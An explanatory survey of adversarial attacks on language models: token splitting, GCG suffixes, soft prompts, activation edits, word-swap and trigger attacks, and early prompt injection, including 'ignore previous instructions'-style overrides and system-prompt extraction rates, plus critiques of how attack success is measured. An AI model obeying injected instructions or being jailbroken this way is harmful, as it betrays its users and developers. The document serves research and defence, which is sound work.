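# Adversarial attacks on large language models: prompts, tokens, gradients and embeddings compared

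## Where an attacker can change what a language model reads

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text plausibly, one small piece at a time. Companies that build chat assistants train these models further to answer helpfully and refuse some requests. In an adversarial attack, someone chooses an input, or changes the numbers the model computes from an input, to make the model do something its developer or user did not intend. An attack can be ordinary English sentences, near-gibberish that a search program assembled, or lists of numbers that correspond to no text.

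Around 2013, researchers showed that slight changes to a picture could make an image classifier give the wrong label, and a large literature on these "adversarial examples" followed. Much of the vocabulary for attacks on language models comes from that literature and does not always fit.

### From a request to an answer

Suppose a user types "Describe a penguin in one sentence" into a chat assistant.

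The software around the model first pastes this text into a chat template, a fixed layout in which special markers show where each message begins and who wrote it. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) come first, then the user's message, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn. If the assistant can search the web or open e-mail, the results go into the same sequence under their own marker. Developers increasingly train models to rank these sources by authority. Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, give the usual order as system, user, assistant, tool output.

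An attacker who is the user can word the message freely, and an outsider can write a web page that the assistant will later fetch. *ChatBug* (Jiang et al., 2024) also observes that the model has to follow the chat template but the user does not, and that text from an untrusted source can imitate the markers of a trusted one.

A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer of Llama 3, a family of models whose weights Meta has published, cuts the string "penguin" into "p" and "enguin". Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, point out that "peng" and "uin" would spell the same word, and that a longer text has exponentially many such alternative splits. Models train almost entirely on the standard split, yet they still understand the others, with accuracy that declines smoothly as the split moves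 further from the standard one. Refusal training seems to carry over less well. On AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, a search over splits raised a small Llama 3 model's average score for useful compliance from 0.023 to 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1, without changing a letter of the requests. (The attacker must be able to submit tokens directly. An ordinary text box applies the standard split.)

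Each token is an index into a table. The model looks up the corresponding row, a list of numbers called an embedding, which contains 4,096 numbers in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. From then on the model handles only numbers, so someone who runs it on their own machine can skip the table and feed in any list they want, including lists that match no token. A sequence of such lists, optimised for some purpose, is called a soft prompt.

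The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. Each layer combines information from the current and earlier positions and produces a new list of numbers for every position. These intermediate lists are called activations. An attacker who controls the running program can add to or subtract from them partway through the stack, without changing the text the user typed.

After the last layer the model turns the final position's activation into one score z for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

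pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. A low value concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high value spreads it more evenly. The software draws one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer ("A penguin is a flightless seabird…") is complete. Anyone who sets the temperature or asks many times can influence the outcome at this stage without changing the input.

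These probabilities also give an attacker something to optimise. Suppose the attacker wants the reply to begin with three particular tokens, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each given the tokens before it. The probability of the opening is their product, 0.36, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that, about 1.02. Raising the opening's probability to 0.9 would lower the loss to about 0.11. A program computes the gradient of the loss by working backwards through the layers, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change with each number in the embeddings.

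### What an attacker alters, and how he finds the alteration

The labels "prompt-based", "token-level" and "embedding" describe what an attacker alters, while "gradient-based" describes how the attacker finds the alteration and can apply to any of the other three. Papers commonly use all four labels as though they were alternatives.

The best-known example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG uses gradients to choose tokens to append to a request, so it is both token-level and gradient-based. The search by Geh and colleagues also works on tokens but uses no gradients. It tries neighbouring ways of splitting the text into tokens and keeps whichever makes the attacker's desired reply most probable.

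How useful a gradient is depends on what the attacker changes. It describes the effect of tiny changes to an embedding, which an embedding attack can make directly. Tokens can only be swapped whole, so GCG uses the gradient to shortlist replacements and then runs the model on them to see which lower the loss. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) say in *The Attacker Moves Second* that this usually takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for a 20-token suffix.

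Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) make the same distinctions in *SoK*, which classifies 272 studies. They first record the attacker's access, then label both the point of intervention and the search mechanism. One method may have several labels. The table below is simpler and gives typical cases.

| What the attacker alters | By hand or direct calculation | By trying variants and scoring the results | With gradients |
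|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Role-play, persuasion, an instruction planted in a web page | Rewrites proposed by a second model; genetic search; reinforcement learning | Readable prompts optimised on the model's own loss |
| Tokens | A short trigger typed by a person | Random token swaps; alternative splits of the same text | Adversarial suffixes such as GCG's |
| Embeddings | Random noise | Possible, but slow with thousands of numbers per token | Soft prompts |
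| Activations | A direction obtained by subtracting averages | Trying different strengths and layers | Directions optimised for a chosen output |

The table excludes temperature and repeated sampling because they change how the software samples the answer rather than what goes into the model, though they matter a good deal for measurement, as discussed later. It also excludes poisoned training data, which damages the weights before anyone types a request.

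### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, and can therefore compute gradients and observe or change activations. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access to it.

An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and look at outputs. If the outputs include probabilities, the attacker can see that a new wording raised the chance of the wanted reply from 0.001 to 0.002, and keep that wording, long before the visible answer changes. If the outputs are only text, refusals look much alike, so the attacker needs a substitute signal, such as grades from a second model for how close each reply came to the wanted one.

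Terms for an attacker's level of access vary. Hong and colleagues call access to probabilities "gray-box". *Safety at Scale* (2025), a survey of attacks on large models, says that in work on images, "score-based" attacks use the probabilities and "decision-based" attacks use only the top labels.

An attacker may need different access to find an attack than to deliver it. Finding a GCG suffix requires gradients, but the suffix itself is text, so the attacker can paste it into the chat window of another model without access to that model's weights, though it may not work there. A soft prompt cannot be delivered this way in its original form because a chat window does not accept embeddings.

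### What the attacker wants

In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material that the model processes for a user, who is usually the victim. For example, a user may ask an assistant to summarize his e-mail, and instructions in one of the messages may cause it to forward his e-mail to a stranger. The two attacks differ in who attacks whom, so the same technique can work for both. Geh and colleagues tested their alternative splits of text into tokens as a jailbreak, as a prompt injection, and as a way past a separate model that screens requests for safety.

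An older goal of these attacks is to make a model misclassify text. For example, an attacker might want a spam filter to pass a spam message as legitimate, or a sentiment classifier to label a scathing film review as positive.

An attacker may also want to make a model's answers worse, or may do so by accident. Chang and colleagues tested assistants on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks while some tool outputs contain injected instructions. When the instructions were in plain text, the open-weight model Kimi-K2 completed 71.5% of the users' tasks and 5.9% of the attacker's. When the injected text imitated template markers, the figures were 35.0% and 29.3%. The users' completion rate fell by more than the attacker's rose, and counting only successful injections would not show that fall.

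Attacks on images have a restriction that most of these attacks lack. The attacker takes a picture x and looks for a change δ that makes the classifier give x + δ a different label, without moving any pixel value by more than a small limit ε, often 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The limit is meant to keep the correct label unchanged. If people still see a penguin in the picture, any label other than "penguin" is an error. Even an attacker who sees only labels works towards that limit, for example by starting with noise heavy enough to cause a mistake and then reducing it for as long as the mistake persists.

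A jailbreaker does not need to hide the attack. They can surround a request with three pages of fiction or append a line of junk text, and the attack succeeds if the model complies. Stealth matters when a person might read the poisoned web page or when a filter rejects text that looks unnatural. An attack that alters a film review must also preserve the review's meaning. No universal limit on the size of a change (ε) exists for text, because changing a single letter, such as turning "not" into "now", can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

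This freedom has helped human attackers more than automated ones. Nasr and colleagues recount that gradient methods needing little computation broke the defences of image models far more effectively than any human could, and that researchers expected the same for language models. Instead, automated attacks on language models have been slow, computationally intensive and hard to tune, and expert humans routinely beat them through creative trial and error.

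### How researchers count successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR). The name suggests a share of attacks, but most papers count requests. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common form in a way equivalent to

ASR = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxₜ J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ)

where q₁ to qₙ are the requests, yᵢₜ is the model's reply to request i on attempt t, with at most K attempts, and J is a judge that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. One success in K attempts is enough to make the request count. Both K and J are choices of the experimenter.

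A developer might train a model to refuse all questions about penguins. A tester could then wrap five questions in the same attack and sample two replies to each.

| Question | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| What do they eat? | Correct answer | Refusal |
| Where do they live? | The question again, in other words | Refusal |
| How tall are they? | Refusal | Correct answer |
| How many eggs do they lay? | Refusal | Remarks about the weather |
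| How fast do they swim? | Refusal | Correct answer, beginning "Sorry to be brief" |

A program that searches for "sorry" and "I cannot" finds neither in four of the ten replies, for an ASR of 40%. A human reader finds three real answers, for 30%. The program counts two useless replies as successes and misses one good reply. Counting the same ten replies by question instead gives 80% (four of five) for the program and 60% (three of five) for the reader.

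Published comparisons have not always given each attack the same number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a well-known result in which an attack that only varied the sampling settings scored 89% on a Llama 2 model, against 31% for GCG. The sampling attack had 392 attempts per request, eight at each of 49 settings, while GCG had one. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, so a request with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds 98% of the time when K is 392. When they repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, the average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 figure climbed.

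Repeating each request 50 times at a high temperature, with no attack at all, gave a success rate of 83% on the smaller Llama 2 chat model. That is close to the 88% that an earlier comparison reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The judges were not identical, and several of the requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, which made the test easier. Still, a method that gets 50 tries should do better than 50 plain repetitions, and few papers check whether it does.

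The budget can even reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, an older open-weight model, Nguyen and colleagues first gave an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request up to 25 replies, and a fictional-scenario attack called DeepInception a single one. Rewriting won by 64% to 32%. With at most five replies each, DeepInception won by 66% to 16%. (Rewriting also lost four of its five starting points in the change, so the number of replies may not explain all of it.)

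Judges, the methods that decide whether an attack succeeded, are at least as large a source of error. Matching refusal phrases takes little compute and is reproducible, but it only checks whether certain words are absent. The phrase list in *PandaGuard* (2025), a toolkit for testing attacks, includes "Hello!", so a reply that greets the user and then complies counts as a refusal. More often, phrase matching overstates the success rate. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and measured a success rate of 96.0% by phrase matching, but 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the replies were. In a sample of 50 Vicuna replies, 31 only translated the request back into English.

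*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which used GPT-4o as the stricter judge, found that phrase matching overstates the success of GCG in particular. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), phrase matching classed GCG as successful on all 22 requests to a small Qwen3 model, while the classifier from HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful requests, classed it as successful on half of them. Phrase matching can also overstate the success of embedding attacks. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), two model judges agreed that 63.6% of 3,360 replies to the embedding attack were harmful, while 19.0% were neither refusals nor harmful answers.

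Replacing the phrase list with a classifier or a language model helps, but it also introduces a definition of harm that the experimenter may never have examined. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that 23 did not define harmfulness and only five developed their own definition. In one of their examples, a model responds to a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla. A phrase matcher scores this as a successful attack, though a human may well judge it harmless.

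A judge's verdicts also depend on the text it is given. Hong and colleagues ran the HarmBench classifier twice over the same saved replies to an attack that disguises requests as analysis tasks. The classifier marked 83% to 94% of replies as harmful, depending on which model had written the disguise, when the behaviour to check for was the attacker's disguised prompt, and 3% to 18% when it was the original request.

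Human judgment is the natural reference, but human raters don't always agree. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), they agreed with each other on 89.0% of judgments about whether a reply gave real help with a harmful request. A difference of a few percentage points between two attacks is well below the 11% rate of disagreement.

Nor does a respectable overall accuracy make a judge fair. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, then for single attempts the expected result is

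measured ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each have a true rate of 50% and a judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for example, the judge's true positive rate and false positive rate are 0.76 and 0.16 on the first model's replies but 0.90 and 0.30 on the second's.

Wan and colleagues applied eight judges to the same GCG outputs from Llama 2 and Llama 3, and one author labelled all 1,040 outputs by hand. By those labels, GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% to Llama 3, which is not a meaningful difference. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, largely because it missed fake news and fake reviews from Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, because it flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs. Llama 3 therefore looks more robust than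 Llama 2 under the HarmBench classifier but less robust under OpenAI's tool.

Rankings were more consistent across judges when the attacks differed more. An attack that deletes a direction associated with refusal from the model's activations scored far higher than GCG with all eight judges, on both models. The gap ranged from 58.1 to 91.0 percentage points depending on the judge.

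## Word swaps and trigger phrases, 2017 to early 2023

Before chat assistants became common, most attacks on language models targeted text classifiers, such as programs that label film reviews positive or negative or sort news articles by topic. The altered text had to keep its meaning, because changing "a terrible film" to "a wonderful film" should change the label. Researchers asked human readers whether the meaning had stayed the same.

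Changing letters is the easiest way to meet this requirement, since people can read misspelled words. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a classifier that read news articles letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier move an article about the centenary of Soweto from World to Science/Technology, with 95% confidence. The attack could alter up to a tenth of an article's characters. It altered 4.2% on average to get a wrong label at 50% confidence, and it still succeeded on more than nine in ten articles when the wrong label had to reach 90% confidence. Human readers' median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

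The classifier was fragile partly because it computed a representation for any string of letters, even non-words. For example, it represented "loral", a misspelling of "local", as most similar to "moral". In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) reduced another letter-by-letter classifier's accuracy to the level of random guessing by changing five characters.

### Replacing words with near-synonyms

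Swapping whole words avoids the misspellings but is more likely to change the text's meaning. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which became a standard method. It needs the classifier's confidence scores but not its weights.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "A charming film with a dull ending" a 0.80 probability of being positive. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and records how far that probability falls. If it is 0.55 without "charming" and 0.90 without "dull", "charming" has an importance of 0.25 and "dull" has an importance of −0.10, so the program starts with "charming". If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the program also adds the new label's gain in probability to that word's importance. It skips very common words such as "the".

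It then looks up to 50 words with embeddings close to that of "charming" in a table built for finding synonyms. It discards words that are a different part of speech and words that make the sentence too different from the original, according to a separate sentence-comparison model. It then tries each remaining word in the sentence and runs the classifier on the result. If "cute" lowers the score to 0.45, the label flips and the attack ends. If several words flip the label, the program picks the one that best preserves the sentence's meaning. If none does, it keeps the word that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

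A synonym table gives the same replacements for a word in every context, and TextFooler sometimes produced sentences like "One man testify the ransom money to the other", where the original had "shows". *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead took its substitutes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words. It left the original word in place when generating alternatives. With a blank in "I like the ___", BERT would rate "dog" as highly as "cat", whereas with "cat" visible its suggestions stay closer to the original. BERT also readily suggests antonyms, so for film reviews the attack used a dictionary to remove them.

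Both methods attacked a version of BERT trained to classify film reviews from IMDB, which average 215 words. The classifier was right on 90.9% of the unaltered reviews. TextFooler reduced its accuracy to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, about 13 per review, and ran the classifier 1,134 times per review. BERT-Attack reduced it to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words and ran the classifier 454 times per review.

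TextFooler's ranking of words by importance accounts for much of its effect. On a set of shorter film reviews, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether reviews that had fooled one classifier would fool others. Reviews altered to fool BERT lowered the accuracy of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time, only from 89.8% to 85.1%, so most of the effect did not transfer. Transfer was stronger on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Examples that had fooled BERT lowered the accuracy of a model called ESIM from 86.5% to 54.6%. Jin and colleagues concluded that examples made against the most accurate model, BERT, transfer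 best, but their figures are mixed. A third review classifier was 84.1% accurate on examples made against BERT and 74.9% accurate on those made against the LSTM.

Li and colleagues found the same difference between tasks. When tested on adversarial examples made against the standard BERT, a larger BERT had 86% accuracy on film reviews but 43% on natural language inference.

Some of the apparent transfer on inference may come from swaps that change the correct answer, which would make every competent model seem to have been fooled. In an example from Jin and colleagues, "a kid is running" follows from "a kid with red hat is running", but "a girl is running" does not. When Li and colleagues tested human judges, accuracy fell from 90% on the original inference pairs to 70% on the altered ones, compared with a fall from 91% to 85% on film reviews. The 20-point drop on inference suggests that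 many of the answers counted as model errors were correct.

Current assistants seem to cope better with altered words, though the evidence is thin. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) used BERT models to replace words in legal questions put to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer model did better than the older one and still performed relatively well, especially on multiple-choice questions. But the replacements came from a general-purpose text-augmentation library, which does not query the target model to find out which words matter. This method is closer to Jin and colleagues' random swaps than to their attack, and BERT also handled random swaps fairly well in 2019. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares character, word, token and synonym changes on six models, but four are versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and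 none has more than about 1.5 billion parameters.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

TextFooler tries its candidates one by one, which is practical with 50 synonyms. If any token may replace any other, a 20-token phrase and a 50,000-token vocabulary allow a million single swaps, and running the model on all of them would be far too slow. HotFlip's lasting contribution was a way to estimate the effects of all these swaps at once.

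Let eᵢ be the embedding of the token now in the text, eⱼ the embedding of a possible replacement, and L the loss that the attacker wants to lower. Let g be the gradient of L at eᵢ. Close to eᵢ the loss behaves almost like a straight slope, so

L(eⱼ) ≈ L(eᵢ) + (eⱼ − eᵢ) · g

and the swap changes the loss by about (eⱼ − eᵢ) · g. The dot means that one multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. A single forward and backward run of the model gives g for every position in the text, and the rest is cheap arithmetic.

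Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the estimate in a different form. They represented each character as a list with a 1 in that character's place and 0 everywhere else, and subtracted the derivative at the old character's place from the derivative at the new one's. The two forms agree, because multiplying such a list by the embedding table picks out one row, so the derivative at place j is eⱼ · g. (They wanted to raise the loss on the correct label rather than lower the loss on a wrong one, which only reverses the sign.)

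The weakness of the estimate is that eⱼ may not be close to eᵢ at all. Take embeddings of just two numbers, x and y, and the loss

L(x, y) = 0.5x − 0.8y + 1.2y²

The current token has the embedding (1, 0), where the loss is 0.5. The gradient is (0.5, −0.8 + 2.4y), which is (0.5, −0.8) here. There are two possible replacements for the token.

| Replacement | Difference from (1, 0) | Estimated change | True loss | True change |
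|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −0.5 − 0.8 = −1.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The estimate ranks (0, 1) first, although that token hardly helps. It misses the effect of the term 1.2y², which has zero slope at y = 0 and so doesn't affect the gradient there. At y = 1 the term adds 1.2 to the loss, which is exactly the error in the estimate. For (−1, 0), where y does not change, the estimate is exact. An attacker who relies on the estimate alone would therefore pick the wrong token, but could find the right one by using the estimate to draw up a shortlist and then running the model on both candidates.

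HotFlip achieved little at first with whole-word swaps. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to be close in meaning and the same part of speech, and under those limits they could create only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the film-review sentences the classifier had labelled correctly. HotFlip's estimate became much more useful once attackers stopped trying to preserve the text.

### Phrases that work on any input

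In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) left the original text unchanged and put a few tokens in front of it. They looked for a universal trigger, one short phrase that would cause the same mistake on every input. Any reader would notice the added phrase, but it is meaningless and does not make a favourable review unfavourable, so the correct label stays the same. They barred words that express sentiment so that the search could not choose "awful".

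To make the model label positive reviews as negative, the search starts by putting "the the the" in front of a batch of positive reviews. It computes the gradient of the loss for the label "negative" at each of the three trigger tokens, averaged over the batch, and uses HotFlip's estimate to score every token in the vocabulary as a replacement. It then runs the model with the most promising replacements at each position to measure their real loss on the batch, keeps several of the best phrases, and repeats with another batch. The averaging makes the phrase universal, because a token that helps on one review but hurts on the others gets a poor score.

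The result was three unrelated words that reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger reduced it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger reduced it to 13%.

Wallace and colleagues found that adding one ordinary word could make natural language inference models wrong on almost all pairs where the second sentence had followed from the first. Putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence cut ESIM's accuracy on these pairs from 89.5% to 0.03%. It also cut the accuracy of a model they had not used in their search for trigger words from 90.9% to 0.5%.

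The triggers transferred because the people who wrote the training examples often used words like "nobody" to create contradictions, and models learned to associate those words with that label. Wallace and colleagues ranked words by how strongly the data associated them with each label, and "nobody" ranked highest for contradiction. They could then find effective triggers from the data alone, without gradients. Putting "no" in front of the second sentence reduced one model's accuracy to 2.3%.

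Reading comprehension was harder to explain in this way. The model had to find the answer to a question in a paragraph, and the trigger surrounded a false answer that the attacker had chosen, such as "new york" for every question beginning with "where". The trigger succeeded on 46.7% of such questions with the model used in the search, but on only 5.9% to 9.4% with three others. Searching with two models that differed only in their random starting values raised the success rate on one of the three from 5.9% to 30.7% and barely changed it on another. Deleting tokens from the phrase raised the 30.7% to 51.3%, though Wallace and colleagues had to query that model to choose which tokens to delete. The longer phrase evidently contained parts that suited only the models used in the search.

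Words that commonly appear near answers in the training data made only slightly better triggers than the false answer alone. But the models relied heavily on the type of question. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question to its first word, "where?", a trigger made of a place name and suitable surrounding words succeeded every time on the model it was made for.

The last target was GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator from 2019. A six-token trigger made its smallest version write explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples. The same trigger did so 58% of the time on a version three times as large. This attack was much closer to later attacks on chat assistants than the film-review attacks were, because it influenced free text instead of a label. However, GPT-2 had no refusal training for the trigger to overcome.

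Most of these phrases read unnaturally, so a person can easily spot them. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes triggers that read naturally and still work.

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used almost the same search for a benign purpose, to find out what a language model had already learned about a task without training it further. They turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank exercise. For film reviews, the model saw the review, then a few trigger tokens, then a blank to complete. The search chose tokens that made the correct label more probable.

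AutoPrompt scores each vocabulary token by the dot product of its embedding with the gradient. It can omit the eᵢ · g term in HotFlip's formula, which is the same for every candidate. It takes the top 10 or 100 tokens, runs the model with each, and keeps the one that gives the correct labels the highest probability. This solves the problem in the worked example above if the shortlist is long enough to include the good token.

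With a hand-written prompt that added "this movie was" to the end of each review, RoBERTa classified 85.2% of the test reviews correctly. The best automatic prompt, which used the trigger tokens "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", raised that to 91.4%. BERT improved from 63.2% to 82.3%. Gibberish can therefore steer a model towards correct answers as well as mistakes, and people are poor at guessing which strings will do either. GCG later applied this combination of gradient shortlist and exact check to assistants that refuse requests.

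### Searching between the tokens

All these methods search by swapping one token for another. Two others search the continuous space between tokens and convert the result to real tokens afterwards.

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, replaced the choice of a token with a set of probabilities. Their method, GBDA, keeps a table Θ with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. A higher number makes a token more likely to appear in that position. The attack adjusts these numbers by gradient descent.

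Drawing a token at random is a jump too, and no gradient passes through it. GBDA gets round this with a technique called Gumbel-softmax. Take the scores in one row, add a random number r from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution) to each, and pick the token with the largest total. This turns out to be the same as drawing a token with the probabilities that the row specifies. GBDA then replaces "pick the largest" with a smooth version:

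πᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + rᵢⱼ) / T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + rᵢᵥ) / T)

T acts like the sampling temperature, so a low value puts nearly all the weight on one token. The model receives the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings, and every step from Θ to the loss now has a gradient.

Because the method only needs quantities with gradients, Guo and colleagues could add the requirements on meaning directly to the loss:

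total loss = misclassification loss + λ₁ · (unnaturalness) + λ₂ · (change of meaning)

One score uses the altered text's improbability under a language model to measure how unnatural it is, and a second score compares the altered text with the original. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two scores. TextFooler, by contrast, can only reject candidates that fail its checks.

An average of token embeddings may not correspond to any real token. In the two-number example, the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) have losses of 0.5 and 0.4. An equal mixture has the embedding (0.5, 0.5) and a lower loss of 0.15, but no token has that embedding, so the attacker can't write it as text. GBDA therefore finishes by drawing real tokens from the optimised probabilities and running the classifier on each resulting text until one fools it.

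GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy on news topics from 95.1% to 2.5%, compared with 10.6% for BERT-Attack. GBDA had some advantage in this comparison because it used the model's weights, while BERT-Attack used only its scores. Guo and colleagues also tested texts drawn from the same probabilities on other classifiers, and report that this matched or beat existing black-box attacks while needing only the classifiers' predicted labels.

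*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ, which works on the embeddings themselves. Wallace and colleagues had already tried a version of the obvious approach, which is to take a small step down the gradient and then move to the nearest real token. They found that it converged more slowly than HotFlip's estimate. It can also get stuck, as the two-number example shows. With a step size of 0.3, the first step goes from (1, 0) to (0.85, 0.24), where the nearest token is still (1, 0), so the search would repeat the same step forever.

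PEZ accumulates small steps in a soft prompt that it carries over from one step to the next. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) explains that PEZ computes the gradient at the nearest real token but applies the step to the soft prompt. In the example, the second step takes the soft prompt from (0.85, 0.24) to (0.70, 0.48), and the third takes it to (0.55, 0.72), which is nearest to (0, 1). The gradient at that token points back, and the search alternates between the two tokens for a while as x keeps falling. The eighth step reaches (−0.20, −0.24), where the nearest token is (−1, 0), the best of the three. The search can keep whichever real prompt had the lowest loss along the way.

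This method is roundabout when there are only three tokens, but with tens of thousands it saves the attacker from running the model on a long list of candidates at every step. However, the nearest token may not behave like the point between tokens that led to it.

### Text attacks on the first open chat models

By early 2023, companies had begun to release chat models trained to avoid offensive or dangerous output. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested whether existing attacks could overcome that training.

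Each attack controlled 30 tokens inside the user's message and had to make the model produce a particular offensive word or phrase of one to three tokens. The marker that opens the assistant's turn came after the attacker's text, as it does in a real chat. Earlier experiments had often let the attacker control everything up to the first word of the output, which is much easier. The attacks were GBDA and ARCA. ARCA is a token-swapping search from 2023 that generalises and outperforms HotFlip and the trigger search. The three targets were GPT-2; a LLaMA model with chat training but no deliberate safety training; and Vicuna, a LLaMA model with both kinds of training.

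| Target model | ARCA, tokens before the question | ARCA, tokens after the question | GBDA, tokens before the question | GBDA, tokens after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

The lenient judging criterion counted any reply that contained the offensive word as a success, including one in which Vicuna's output followed the swearing with a disclaimer that it was a joke. Even so, neither attack had a success rate above 8% on Vicuna.

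Carlini and colleagues doubted that safety training had made Vicuna robust, because an attack that searches poorly can fail even on a vulnerable model. To distinguish a robust model from a poor attack, they built puzzles to which they already knew a solution. For example, GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack" the likely next token is a closing bracket. They took many such text fragments, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded the rarest next token that any of the sequences produced. They then tested whether the attacks could find a sequence that produced that token.

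ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. The puzzles used harmless target words and GPT-2, which has no safety training, so refusals did not cause the failures. Since both attacks missed most of the solutions known to exist, their failure to find a solution for a model does not show that none exists.

Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept images as well as text. Such models convert a picture into lists of numbers that enter the language model alongside the token embeddings. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly without having to convert the result back into tokens. Starting from random noise and taking at most 500 steps, the attack made all four models produce the chosen offensive text every time. Three of the four were built on Vicuna,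 which had resisted the text attacks. Each image was optimised on the model it targeted, so the 100% success rate does not show whether the images would work on other models.

They concluded that the failure of existing text attacks was no evidence that chat models were safe, and conjectured that a better search over text might well succeed where ARCA and GBDA had failed. The image results showed that some numerical inputs could overcome the safety training, but text can produce only a limited set of inputs, possibly including none of the harmful ones. The puzzles made that harder to believe, because they had shown how easily the searches missed text that would have worked. GCG, which appeared the following month, was the first widely known attack to find such text for chat models automatically.

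## Attacks in plain language, from 2022

In tests by Carlini and colleagues, ARCA and GBDA each succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, even with full access to its weights. By then, ordinary users had already been getting around the refusals of much larger assistants with prompts in plain English. They needed no gradients and saw only the replies. Researchers tried to explain why these prompts worked and built programs to generate more.

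### Instructions hidden in data

In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main text generator, to translate a sentence from English to French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the translation request and output a silly phrase, and GPT-3 did so. It did the same when Goodside warned it beforehand that the text might contain tricks.

The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Suppose a website looks up visitors by pasting whatever they type into a database command. A visitor who types a command can delete the whole table. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, and Willison hoped that language models would one day accept instructions and data separately too. In April 2023 he added that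 this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing models. Chat templates do not provide this separation, because the model still reads everything as one sequence of tokens.

Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, measured how often such overrides worked. They took prompts for 35 simple applications, such as correcting grammar, and put handwritten instructions where the user's text belonged. On the newest GPT-3 model, the best instructions made the model print a string of the attacker's choice in 58.6% of attempts and reveal the application's own prompt in 23.6%. Adding a ten-character separator to the attack raised the rate for printing the string from 43.6% to 58.6%. The model printed a harmless string 70.0% of the time but a violent one only 49.3%.

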